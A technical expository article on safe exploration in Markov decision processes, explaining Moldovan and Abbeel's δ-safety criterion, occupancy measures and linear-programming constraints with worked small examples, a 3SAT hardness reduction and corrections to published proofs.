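# Linear programs that keep an exploring agent able to return: what they guarantee and how loose they are

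## Markov decision processes, return paths and occupancy measures

Safe exploration means letting an agent learn about an unfamiliar environment by acting in it, without letting it do anything it cannot undo. One way to make this precise is to require that the agent always be able to return to where it started. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) proposed this criterion and a method for enforcing it that relies on linear programming, a standard and fast kind of optimisation. Its motivating examples are a skier who avoids slopes leading into a valley with no lift back up, and a novice model helicopter pilot who at first flies low enough that shutting the helicopter down would still end in a safe landing.

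Most exploration algorithms take no such precaution. They steer the agent with an exploration bonus, an extra reward for trying actions whose effects it does not yet know well. In the R-MAX algorithm the bonus equals the largest reward available anywhere, so an unvisited valley attracts the agent as strongly as an unvisited hilltop. If the agent can always climb out again, a wrong turn only delays it, and it eventually explores everything. The proofs that such algorithms explore efficiently assume that the agent can always get out. This is false in the skier's valley, where the agent goes down, collects its bonus and cannot leave to explore the rest of the mountain.

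Moldovan and Abbeel showed this in small grid worlds where each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares around it. A version of R-MAX adapted to use these observations got stuck before it had seen the whole map. In randomly generated grids, adding a safety constraint raised the fraction of squares the agent explored, even though it restricted the agent's moves, because it kept the agent from getting trapped in pits.

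### States, policies, traps and beliefs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to each next state s′ after taking action a in state s. It usually also has a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A run is one realised sequence of states and actions. One policy can produce many runs, since both the policy and the environment can involve chance.

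The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, weights whatever happens at step t by γᵗ. Moldovan and Abbeel build γ into the dynamics rather than treating it as impatience, as is common. They multiply every transition probability by γ and send the remaining probability, 1−γ, to an "end" state. The chance that exploration stops at any given step is then 1−γ, and γ fixes the distribution of the recall time T, the random step at which the agent stops exploring and has to head home.

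The home state s₀ is the state the agent must remain able to return to. The return probability of a state s under a given policy is the probability that a run starting in s and following that policy reaches s₀ at least once. A trap is a state, or group of states, whose return probability is zero under every policy.

An explorer does not know the transition probabilities, so Moldovan and Abbeel represent its knowledge by a belief β, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. In the grid world, every unseen square is equally likely to have any of the five heights, and looking at a square reveals its height. Averaging the transition probabilities under the belief yields a single MDP, the mean model. Bonus-driven methods such as R-MAX plan in this mean model, choosing the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards plus bonuses.

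An agent needs some prior information of this sort if there are traps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. Without further information, an agent can find out which is which only by trying, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. The paper's remedy is to let the agent ask a mentor. A belief helps to the extent that it connects what the agent has seen with what it has not. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow transition probabilities in different states to be correlated, so that the agent can learn about a slope before stepping onto it. They remark that safe exploration usually depends on such correlations.

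### Two meanings of "ergodic"

The assumption that fails in the valley is called ergodicity, a word with two uses that are easy to mix up.

Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy or, informally, if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Other work usually calls such an MDP "communicating". *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) defines a communicating MDP as one whose diameter, the greatest distance from one state to another, is finite. Plaut and colleagues argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes, in this or another form, that the agent can recover from any error.

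In the other sense, a process is ergodic if the average along one very long run equals the average over many runs at one moment. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk per trip that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. Averaged over many robots making one trip each, the direct route earns about 89 points and the safe route earns 80. But a single robot that keeps taking the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually, so its long-run average is zero.

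Neither property implies the other. If two rooms are joined by a door and the agent may stay or cross at every step, each room is reachable from the other, so the MDP is ergodic in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense. But under the policy "always stay", a run's average reward depends on the room where it started, however long the run lasts. Conversely, after a very long time nearly all the robots on the direct route are wrecks, so the average over robots is close to zero, and so is the average along any one robot's run. Baumann and colleagues prove that the two averages agree at late times whenever the process settles, without cycling, into a single group of states that it then keeps revisiting. Here that group is the wrecked state, which a robot cannot leave, so the MDP is not ergodic in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense.

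A stricter textbook notion, the "ergodic MDP", requires every deterministic policy to keep revisiting every state. Baumann and colleagues call it quite restrictive. For a way back to exist, one suitable policy is enough.

### Occupancy measures and the flow equation

To put a requirement about return into an optimisation problem, one needs a description of what a policy does that is easy to optimise over. Policies themselves are awkward for this, because the effect of an action depends on how often the agent gets to the state where it is available. The occupancy measure deals with the difficulty by counting visits directly. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, write it as

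x(s,a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ],

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. In words, x(s,a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with a use at step t counting for γᵗ.

These numbers cannot be arbitrary, because the agent has to arrive in a state before it can act there. Let μ(s′) be the probability that a run starts in s′. That start contributes μ(s′) to the visits to s′. Any later visit, at step t, must follow some action a in some state s at step t−1:

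Pr(sₜ = s′) = Σₛ Σₐ P(s′|s,a) · Pr(sₜ₋₁ = s, aₜ₋₁ = a).

Multiply both sides by γᵗ, written as γ·γᵗ⁻¹, and add up over all steps from t = 1 on. On the right, the sum of γᵗ⁻¹ · Pr(sₜ₋₁ = s, aₜ₋₁ = a) is just x(s,a) again. Adding back the starting mass gives the flow equation, one for each state s′:

Σₐ x(s′,a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a).

Visits to a state equal its starting mass plus γ times the expected inflow.

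Summing the flow equation over all states s′ gives an equation for the total occupancy X. The starting probabilities sum to 1, as do the transition probabilities out of each state-action pair, so X = 1 + γX and therefore X = 1/(1−γ). *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) derives the same total more directly. The agent is in one state and takes one action at each step, so step t adds γᵗ to the total, and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ).

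Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the occupancy measure by 1−γ, which turns it into a probability distribution. If exploration stops at each step with probability 1−γ, then (1−γ)x(s,a) is the probability that the agent is in state s, about to take action a, when exploration stops.

The construction also runs backwards. Given any non-negative numbers x(s,a) that satisfy the flow equation, divide by the total for each state:

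π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σₐ′ x(s,a′).

This policy produces exactly the occupancy measure x. Substituting π(a|s) times the total visits to s for x(s,a) in the flow equation gives a system of linear equations for the total visits, one per state. The system has only one solution because its matrix, I − γP_π, has an inverse, by an expansion that *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (2026) sets out. The true visit counts of π also solve the system, so they must equal the totals in x.

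States that are never visited are an exception, because the division is then zero by zero. For these states, Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, use a default rule fixed beforehand. Policies that differ only in states they never reach have the same x. The correspondence between policies and feasible occupancy measures is therefore strictly one-to-one only if the agent can reach every state, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as one-to-one.

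We also lose nothing by considering only policies that depend on the current state alone. According to *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018), every policy, even one that uses the whole history of the run, has the same occupancy measure as some policy of this kind, which may randomise.

### A three-state example

The following numbers are a calculation from the definitions, not a published result. The example has three states: home, field and trap. At home the agent can wait or go out, and going out always leads to the field. In the field it can go back, which always takes it home, or search, which keeps it in the field with probability 0.9 and moves it to the trap with probability 0.1. In the trap it can only wait. Runs start at home, and γ = 0.8.

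Take the policy that always goes out from home and, in the field, tosses a fair coin between searching and going back. Write h, f and z for the total discounted visits to home, field and trap. The flow equations are

h = 1 + 0.8 · 0.5f

f = 0.8h + 0.8 · 0.5 · 0.9f

z = 0.8 · 0.5 · 0.1f + 0.8z.

The equation for f simplifies to 0.64f = 0.8h, so f = 1.25h. Putting this into the equation for h gives h = 1 + 0.5h, hence h = 2 and f = 2.5. Then 0.2z = 0.1, so z = 0.5. Since the coin is fair, the 2.5 visits to the field split into x(field, search) = 1.25 and x(field, back) = 1.25. The check goes through for each state:

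| State | Starting mass | γ × expected inflow | Total visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1 | 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 | 2 |
| Field | 0 | 0.8 × (2 + 0.9 × 1.25) = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Trap | 0 | 0.8 × (0.1 × 1.25 + 0.5) = 0.5 | 0.5 |

The total is 5, as it should be, since 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Dividing 1.25 by 2.5 recovers the fair coin.

Multiplying by 1 − γ = 0.2 gives recall probabilities of 0.4 for home, 0.5 for the field and 0.1 for the trap. The agent can return home from the field, so a recalled agent gets home with probability 0.9. Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level δ is a lower bound on this kind of probability.

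The discounting matters because a long-run measure would give no weight to the period when the agent could still get home. Singh and colleagues use such a measure, the long-run share of time that the process spends on each state and action. Under the coin-tossing policy, every visit to the field carries a 5% risk of the trap, so the agent eventually falls in and the long-run measure puts all its weight on the trap.

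### Why linear programming applies

A linear program is the problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Each inequality restricts the solution to one side of a flat boundary, so the permitted region has flat faces. Standard methods can find the best point in this region efficiently, even with many variables.

The flow equations are linear in x once the transition probabilities are fixed. So are expected rewards. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so one can collect all the terms that belong to the same state and action:

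E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] = Σₛ Σₐ r(s,a) x(s,a).

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) gives the short proof for runs of fixed length. The same proof works for costs, with a cost c(s,a) in place of the reward. If searching the field gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the expected reward of the policy above is 1.25. If each step in the trap has a cost of 1, the policy's expected cost is 0.5.

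These quantities are nonlinear in the policy. Let q be the probability of searching when in the field. Solving the flow equations for general q gives x(field, search) = 10q/(4.5 − q). Raising q from 0.5 to 1 more than doubles x(field, search), from 1.25 to about 2.86, because an agent that never goes back also spends more of its time in the field. But the time in the trap is 0.4 times x(field, search) for every q.

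The best policy in a known MDP can thus be found by solving a linear program that maximises expected reward over non-negative numbers x(s,a) satisfying the flow equations. Normalising the solution gives the policy. The example has five variables, one for each available state-action pair, and three equations. A limit on an expected cost adds one linear inequality, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes for budget constraints.

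Efroni and colleagues point out that the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomise. Suppose that the limit on the trap's expected cost is 0.5. Always searching has an expected cost of about 1.14, which breaks the limit. The other deterministic policies never search and earn nothing. The coin-tossing policy meets the limit exactly and earns 1.25, the most that any policy can earn under it.

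All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known. They are the coefficients of the flow equation, so when an agent has a belief over several MDPs, each MDP has its own set of equations, and the same policy will generally have a different occupancy measure in each.

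## What it means for exploration to be δ-safe

In the three-state example the recalled agent got home with probability 0.9, but it knew the transition probabilities. Moldovan and Abbeel define a similar number for an agent that has only a belief. The agent follows an outbound policy πₒ from home until the recall time T and then switches to a return policy πᵣ. Write S_T for the state in which recall finds it. Write ρ(s; πᵣ, P) for the return probability of state s under πᵣ in the MDP with transition probabilities P. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

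E_β [ E_{πₒ,T} [ ρ(S_T; πᵣ, P) ] ] ≥ δ.

The innermost term, ρ, averages over all the runs that πᵣ might produce from one starting state in one MDP, with no time limit on the return. The middle expectation keeps the MDP fixed and averages over outbound runs and recall times, which together determine where the agent is at recall. The outer expectation averages over the MDPs, weighting each by its probability under the belief β. The same P applies on the way out and on the way back, so a passage that is shut on one leg is also shut on the other.

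Suppose the agent does not know how dangerous searching the field is. It considers two models equally likely: a mild one, in which each search leads to the trap with probability 0.1, and a harsh one, in which the probability is 0.3. (The figures here and in the other small examples below are calculations from the definition.) As before, γ = 0.8, the outbound policy always leaves home and tosses a fair coin in the field, and the return policy goes back from the field. In both models, ρ is 1 at home and in the field and 0 in the trap. The middle expectation is 0.9 in the mild model. In the harsh model, the flow equations give 1.8 visits to home, 2 to the field and 1.2 to the trap, so the agent is in the trap when recalled with probability 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, and the middle expectation is 0.76. The outer average is (0.9 + 0.76)/2 = 0.83, so the policy is δ-safe for every δ up to 0.83.

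Moldovan and Abbeel also describe the definition informally, saying that if we stopped a δ-safe policy at any time, we could return home with probability δ. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) makes the stronger claim that their method ensures "there always exists a policy to return to the start state". The formula guarantees less than either description. It constrains one overall average, so the policy in the example is 0.8-safe even though its return probability in the harsh model is 0.76.

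The definition also fixes the return policy before averaging over models, so a single return policy has to serve every model. Moldovan and Abbeel write a policy as a table of probabilities, one for each state and action, so it depends only on the current state. In a single known MDP, the agent loses nothing by ignoring its history. With several possible MDPs it can lose a good deal, because what it has seen is evidence about which MDP it is in. In an example from *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023), the agent is in one of three environments and does not know which. It can ask two questions, whose answers depend on the environment, and then it has to guess. A guess leads to the target only if it is correct, so the agent can be sure of success only if it first uses the answers to work out which environment it is in.

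*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) studies strategies that must work in two environments, and gives cases where a randomised strategy does better in both than any deterministic one. In other cases, a strategy with infinite memory does better in both than any with finite memory. If return policies could use memory, more outbound policies might therefore count as δ-safe. The agent would still have one return policy for all models, but that policy could react to what the agent observes on the way.

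### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel consider three alternatives that may seem more intuitive and give a counterexample to each.

A state cannot always be labelled safe or unsafe, because its safety can depend on what the agent does there and how often. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) does use such labels, forbidding every state-action pair that is not safe, and its agent does not know in advance which pairs are safe. Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample to this kind of labelling, an MDP in which two policies take action a in the start state S and use state B. One policy then alternates between two actions and is safe at level 0.8. The other keeps repeating a third action and, with probability 1, ends up in a sink state, which it cannot leave.

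The same thing happens in the three-state example with a known risk of 0.1 per search. If the agent searches with probability q whenever it is in the field, its return probability is 1 − 0.8q/(4.5 − q), which is at least 0.9 exactly when q is at most 0.5. But every policy with q strictly between 0 and 1 uses the same states and actions. Forbidding the search would therefore rule out the safe policies that search, while allowing it would permit unsafe ones such as q = 0.99.

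A repeated risk is also worse when recall comes later. An agent that always searches will eventually fall into the trap, but with γ = 0.8 recall usually comes early enough that its return probability is 0.77. With γ = 0.99, that probability is only 0.10.

The definition of δ-safety requires the agent to choose a return policy without knowing which MDP it is in. An alternative condition would let the return policy differ from one MDP to the next, and require only that, with probability at least δ under the belief, the true MDP is one in which some policy is certain to bring the agent home. In Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample, the agent can go from S to a state B, and there are two possible MDPs, each with probability 0.5. The way back leads through U in one and through L in the other. A way back exists in both, so the alternative condition holds even for δ = 1. But an agent recalled in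 B does not know which way to go. If it cannot undo a wrong turn and chooses U with probability u, it gets home with probability 0.5u + 0.5(1 − u) = 0.5, whatever u is. This is the value that the actual definition gives.

The last alternative is to compute the return probability in the mean model, which is convenient because it replaces the whole belief with one MDP. Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample with three states, a single action and two equally likely MDPs, in which repeating the action is unsafe under the belief but safe in the mean model.

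Suppose, for example, that the only way home from the field is through a door that either always opens or never does, with probability 0.5 each. An agent recalled in the field gets home with probability 0.5, and trying again after a failure is useless. The mean model replaces the door's fixed but unknown state with an independent 0.5 chance of success on each attempt. In that model, the agent gets home within three attempts with probability 0.875, and it is certain to get home if it keeps trying.

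The mean model can also underestimate the return probability. With the mild and harsh models above, it has a risk of 0.2 per search and gives 0.822, slightly below the correct 0.83.

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, where it could get stuck in craters. When they imposed a safety level of 0.98 on the mean model, the rover did as poorly as with no safety constraint. Their own constraint accounts for uncertainty in the belief. At the same safety level, it let the rover reduce the entropy of the height model, a measure of how uncertain the heights still are, by 7,680, compared with 3,214 for unconstrained exploration.

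### Certain return: the case δ = 1

If δ = 1, return must be certain for almost every combination of model, outbound run and recall time, with exceptions having total probability zero. The definition averages the return probability ρ(S_T; πᵣ, P) over these combinations. Because this probability never exceeds 1, a value below 1 in one case cannot be offset by a value above 1 in another. The average can therefore equal 1 only if the return probability is 1 in all cases except a set with probability zero.

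If the belief covers finitely many models, each with positive probability, and exploration stops at each step with probability 1 − γ, then every step has a positive chance of being the last in every model. Return therefore has to be certain from every state that the outbound policy can reach in any of the models, so "at any time" is an accurate description. Moldovan and Abbeel's method also works with a fixed recall time, but then the condition covers only the states that the agent can occupy at that step.

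The exact probabilities in the belief do not matter either, as long as they are positive. Van der Vegt and colleagues note that, for policies that must reach a target with probability 1, it makes no difference whether there is a prior over the MDPs.

In an earlier version of their paper, Moldovan and Abbeel used this strict standard in their experiments. They counted a move from one square to another as safe if some policy was guaranteed to bring the agent back, given only the heights it already knew. The later version allows lower values of δ because, in most environments, there is a small chance that an unlucky sequence of events breaks the system. In one of its grid worlds, there is a lot to discover east of the start, but the way back crosses a square of unknown height. One of the five possible heights would block it, so return is possible with probability 0.8, and an explorer with δ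 = 1 never goes east. On the simulated Martian terrain, safe exploration at δ = 1 was not possible.

The problem is still hard when return must be certain, because the agent needs one return policy that works in all the models. In a single MDP, a search through the graph of states can find a policy that is certain to reach its target. Van der Vegt and colleagues report that a polynomial-time method also exists for two environments. For an arbitrary number of environments, they prove that deciding whether such a policy exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory but possibly a very long running time. Their policies may depend on the history, and even the smallest one that works may need memory exponential in the number of environments.

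### Why the exact constraint is hard to enforce

Moldovan and Abbeel state that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard for general δ. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof starts from a standard hard problem called 3SAT. An instance of 3SAT is a logical formula made of clauses, where each clause joins three variables, possibly negated, with "or". The question is whether one can set the variables to true or false so that every clause is true. An example with two clauses is

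(u or v or w) and (not-u or not-v or w).

Moldovan and Abbeel turn the formula into an exploration problem in which the agent has to return from a state S to the home state D. Between S and D is one layer of three states for each clause, with one state for each term. The agent has to pass through one state in every layer. It can leave a state only if the corresponding term is true; otherwise it is stuck there. The exits from states that depend on the same variable are linked. The exits from the two states labelled w are either both open or both shut, and whenever the exit from u is open, the exit from not-u is shut. The agent believes that every assignment of true and false to the variables is equally likely.

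Suppose the outbound policy goes from D to S and stays there, so that the agent is in S at any recall after the start. Some return policy then gets home with positive probability exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If an assignment satisfies the formula, it makes at least one term true in each clause. A return policy that goes through the states for those terms gets home in the corresponding model, so it has a positive probability of success. Conversely, if some return policy gets home with positive probability, then in some model it passes through an open state in every layer, and the assignment for that model makes every clause true.

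In the example, six of the eight assignments satisfy the formula. Going through w in both layers works in the four models where w is true, so it succeeds with probability 0.5. Going through u and then not-v works in two models, and going through u and then not-u never works. The best return probability is 0.5, although a way home exists in six of the eight models, because the agent has to pick a route without knowing which model it is in, just as it had to choose between U and L.

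In the published proof, Moldovan and Abbeel write that if the formula is satisfiable, the outbound policy is p-safe for any p > 0. This is too strong, because the return probability from S in the example cannot exceed 0.5. But a route through n layers depends on at most n variables, so if its terms do not contradict one another, it is open with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ. The argument works if the safety level is set to 2⁻ⁿ.

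The construction also doesn't quite prove the theorem, which is about whether any δ-safe policy exists. It lets the agent remain in any state, including its home state D, and never leaving home is perfectly safe, so a δ-safe policy always exists. Strictly, the construction shows that it is hard to tell whether a given outbound policy is δ-safe. Removing the option of staying in D gives the full theorem. The recall time is random, and with probability 1 − γ the recall comes immediately, while the agent is still at home. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the agent can never get home after leaving, so every outbound policy has a return probability of exactly 1 − γ. If it is satisfiable, waiting in S gives a return probability of at least 1 − γ + γ·2⁻ⁿ. With δ set to 1 − γ + γ·2⁻ⁿ, a δ-safe policy exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

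The difficulty comes from having to use one policy under different transition probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers the problem of finding one policy that does best on a weighted average of several models. This can be NP-hard when the models' transition probabilities differ, but if only their rewards differ, one can average the rewards and solve a single ordinary MDP. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, note that most methods for the harder case are approximate. Their own algorithm improves the policy step by step until it reaches a local maximum, which may not be the best policy overall. Finding the best return policy is a problem of the same kind, with a reward of 1 for reaching home.

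Even small problems of this type can be hard. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves NP-hardness with only two possible sets of transition probabilities, although it requires the policy to do well under the worse set rather than on average. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (Brown, 2022) shows that if an adversary can change both rewards and transitions between runs, learning to do nearly as well as the best fixed policy is NP-hard even when each run has only three steps.

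Moldovan and Abbeel were not surprised by their result, because similar problems are NP-hard in partially observable MDPs, where the agent cannot see the full state. A belief over several MDPs is a special case of a partially observable MDP. Van der Vegt and colleagues explain that one can combine the MDPs into a single MDP whose state includes a label for the original MDP the agent is in. The agent sees everything except the label, which never changes.

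### Two senses of "relaxation"

Moldovan and Abbeel's method makes two changes to the requirement that the agent can always return, one that loosens it and one that tightens it. The method as a whole is therefore not a relaxation, which in optimisation means loosening a constraint so that more solutions satisfy it.

Requiring an average return probability of at least δ relaxes the requirement that return be certain. Every policy that meets the strict requirement also meets the weaker one, and for δ < 1 other policies may meet it too. The agent gains freedom to explore but gives up some safety.

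The linear program's requirement is stricter than the one on the average. Because the exact return probability is hard to optimise, Moldovan and Abbeel replace it with a lower bound that is easy to compute and require the bound to be at least δ. Every policy that satisfies the linear program is therefore δ-safe, but the program may exclude some δ-safe policies because their bound is below δ. In optimisation terms, the linear program is an inner approximation of the set of δ-safe policies. Moldovan and Abbeel describe the new constraint as "stricter, but now tractable", and the earlier version of their paper calls this step a "conservative approximation".

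This second change restricts exploration in exchange for speed, but it does not reduce safety below the level set by δ. The linear program can exclude even a policy under which the agent is certain to be able to return, because it applies an uncertainty penalty whenever the agent does not know where an action leads, even if every possible destination is harmless.

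## The linear program, with known and with uncertain dynamics

An agent that knows its transition probabilities incurs no uncertainty penalty, and for such an agent a linear program enforces δ-safety exactly.

### When the agent knows the transition probabilities

In a single known MDP, the agent can plan its return first and its exploration second. Let the best return probability v(s) be the highest probability of reaching home from state s under any return policy. Moldovan and Abbeel turn this probability into an expected reward by changing the MDP. The agent earns a reward of 1 at home and 0 elsewhere, and any action it takes at home ends the run. The total reward is therefore 1 if the agent reaches home and 0 otherwise, so the expected total equals the return probability. If the run did not end at home, the agent could collect the reward repeatedly, and the expected total would count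 visits instead.

A small linear program finds these values. They are the smallest non-negative numbers with v(s₀) = 1 and, for every other state s and every action a,

v(s) ≥ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

In the three-state example, going back from the field leads home for certain, so v(field) = 1. For the trap, the inequality is v(trap) ≥ v(trap), which any number satisfies, so v(trap) is 0 only because we take the smallest solution. A single return policy achieves v(s) from every state s, since the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there.

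The second step chooses the outbound policy. Since (1−γ)x(s,a) is the probability that recall finds the agent in s, about to take action a, the return probability at recall is

E[v(S_T)] = Σₛ Σₐ x(s,a)(1−γ)v(s).

This is again an expected reward: the agent earns (1−γ)v(s) for each step it spends in s. With ξ(s,a) for the exploration bonus, the full program is

maximise Σₛ Σₐ x(s,a)[r(s,a) + ξ(s,a)]

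over non-negative x(s,a) that satisfy the flow equations for runs starting at s₀ and the safety constraint

Σₛ Σₐ x(s,a)(1−γ)v(s) ≥ δ.

This derivation is exact. If x satisfies the constraint, the policy it describes is δ-safe, because the best return policy brings the agent home with probability at least δ. Conversely, if some return policy makes an outbound policy δ-safe, the best return policy does at least as well from every state, so the outbound policy's occupancy measure satisfies the constraint.

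In the three-state example with δ = 0.9, the constraint requires at least 4.5 of the 5 discounted visits to fall outside the trap. This is the same as the earlier limit of 0.5 on the trap's expected cost, so the coin-tossing policy is again optimal.

The program stays linear because the agent may use one policy on the way out and another on the way back. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) instead looks for a single policy that maximises a discounted reward and also completes a task with probability 1. This takes two occupancy measures, one for the reward and one for the task, and both must describe the same policy. The paper enforces this with variables that can only be 0 or 1, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program. Such programs are generally much harder to solve than linear ones.

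### Why one constraint needs randomisation in at most one state

The best policy may have to randomise, but it never has to do so in more than one state. If a linear program of this kind has a best solution, it has one at a corner of the permitted region, where there are at most as many non-zero variables as equations. An MDP with n states has n flow equations, and the safety constraint becomes one more if we add a variable for the amount by which its left side exceeds δ. A corner therefore has at most n + 1 non-zero variables. If the agent visits every state, it uses at least one action in each, which accounts for n of them. At most one is left, so at most one state can have a second action. The same limit holds if the agent never visits some states, because all the terms in their flow equations are zero and each such state drops out of the count along with its equation.

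*On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same count for a problem about long-run averages, with an ergodicity assumption to ensure the agent visits every state. The result is much older. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) showed that, for long-run averages, the agent needs at most to choose between two deterministic policies by tossing a biased coin at every step. In a note added in proof, they report that the agent has to randomise in only one state, between two actions. For discounted rewards, *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) proves that with M constraints, an optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a deterministic one.

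The agent can also toss the coin just once, before the run starts. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) shows that an optimal policy under one constraint has the same occupancy measure as a random choice between two deterministic policies that differ in only one state. By the paper's formula, tossing a fair coin on every visit to the field gives the same occupancy measure as choosing once between "always search", with probability 0.4375, and "always go back", with probability 0.5625. The two schemes therefore correspond to the same solution of the linear program, although they expose individual runs to different risks.

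### An exact correction to the mean model

When the agent has only a belief over several MDPs, Moldovan and Abbeel want to plan in the mean model alone, so that they can use a single occupancy measure to compute both the exploration reward and the safety constraint. Because the mean model can give the wrong return probability, they adjust its rewards to compensate.

Their starting point is an identity, Lemma 3 in the paper. Fix a policy π and let V_P(s) be its expected total reward from state s in the MDP with transition probabilities P. In each MDP, this value is the reward for the next action plus the value of wherever the agent goes next:

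V_P(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ R(s,a) + Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V_P(s′) ].

Now average over the belief, writing r and p for the average rewards and transition probabilities. The difficulty is in the last term, since both P and V_P vary from one MDP to another. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance of the two factors:

E_β[P(s′|s,a) V_P(s′)] = p(s′|s,a) E_β[V_P(s′)] + E_β[(P(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,a)) V_P(s′)].

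Adding up the covariances over all next states gives the correction

σ_π(s,a) = Σₛ′ E_β[(P(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,a)) V_P(s′)].

The average value V̄(s) = E_β[V_P(s)] therefore satisfies

V̄(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + σ_π(s,a) + Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V̄(s′) ].

This is the equation for the value of π in the mean model with rewards r + σ_π. By Lemma 3, this value equals the average value under the belief, for every starting state.

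The correction can be positive or negative. In the example with a mild and a harsh model, where each search leads to the trap with probability 0.1 or 0.3, it raises the value of the coin-tossing policy from 0.822 in the mean model to the correct 0.83. A search keeps the agent in the field with probability 0.9 in the mild model and 0.7 in the harsh one, and an agent in the field will get home after a later recall with probability 0.875 in the mild model and 0.7 in the harsh one. Both probabilities are higher in the mild model, so their covariance is positive. It equals 0.1 × 0.0875 = 0.00875, or 0.007 after multiplying by γ. The policy makes 1.11 discounted searches in the mean model, so the total correction is about 0.008.

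Lemma 3 does not make the problem easy, because computing σ_π requires the policy's value in every MDP that the belief allows. The rewards of the mean model would therefore depend on the policy we are trying to find.

### A gap in the proof, and how to fill it

The published proof subtracts the two value equations. Let Δ(s) be the difference between the average value under the belief and the value in the corrected mean model. The rewards and corrections cancel, leaving

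Δ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) Δ(s′).

Moldovan and Abbeel observe that the value function of an MDP without rewards satisfies the same equation as Δ, and conclude from its uniqueness that Δ is zero. This is correct on the outbound leg, because each transition probability includes a factor γ. The largest absolute value of Δ is therefore at most γ times itself and must be zero.

However, the return leg has no discounting. In a state that the agent can never leave, the equation is Δ(s) = Δ(s), which any number satisfies, so the proof needs a separate argument for such states.

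Suppose that, under π, the mean model has a closed class, a group of states that the agent keeps revisiting and never leaves. Home cannot belong to it, because reaching home ends the run. The mean model's probability of leaving the class is the average, over the belief, of the probabilities of leaving it in each MDP. This average is zero and none of the probabilities is negative, so the class must be closed in almost every MDP. The average return probability from the class is therefore zero.

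The corrected mean model also gives zero inside the class. There is no reward there, and the correction is zero because next states inside the class have value zero and next states outside it have probability zero. So Δ is zero throughout the class. From any other state s, a run in the mean model eventually reaches home or enters a closed class. Δ(s) is an average of the values of Δ in those places, which are all zero, so Δ is zero everywhere.

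### A penalty that does not depend on the policy

Theorem 2 replaces σ_π with a penalty computable from the belief alone. The theorem relies only on every value V_P lying between 0 and 1. This holds on the return leg because the value there is the probability of returning, and on the outbound leg because each step earns at most 1−γ and the discounted number of steps is 1/(1−γ).

Consider a single term (P − p)V_P of the correction. If P is larger than p, the term is at least zero. If P is smaller than p, the term is lowest when V_P is 1, so it is at least P − p. In both cases it is at least min(0, P − p). Hence

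σ_π(s,a) ≥ σ(s,a) = Σₛ′ E_β[min(0, P(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,a))].

Lowering the rewards never raises the value of a policy. So for every policy π and every starting state, the value of π in the mean model with rewards r + σ is a lower bound on its average value under the belief.

The bound assumes the worst case for each MDP, in which the agent is certain to return from next states that are less likely than in the mean model and cannot return from those that are more likely.

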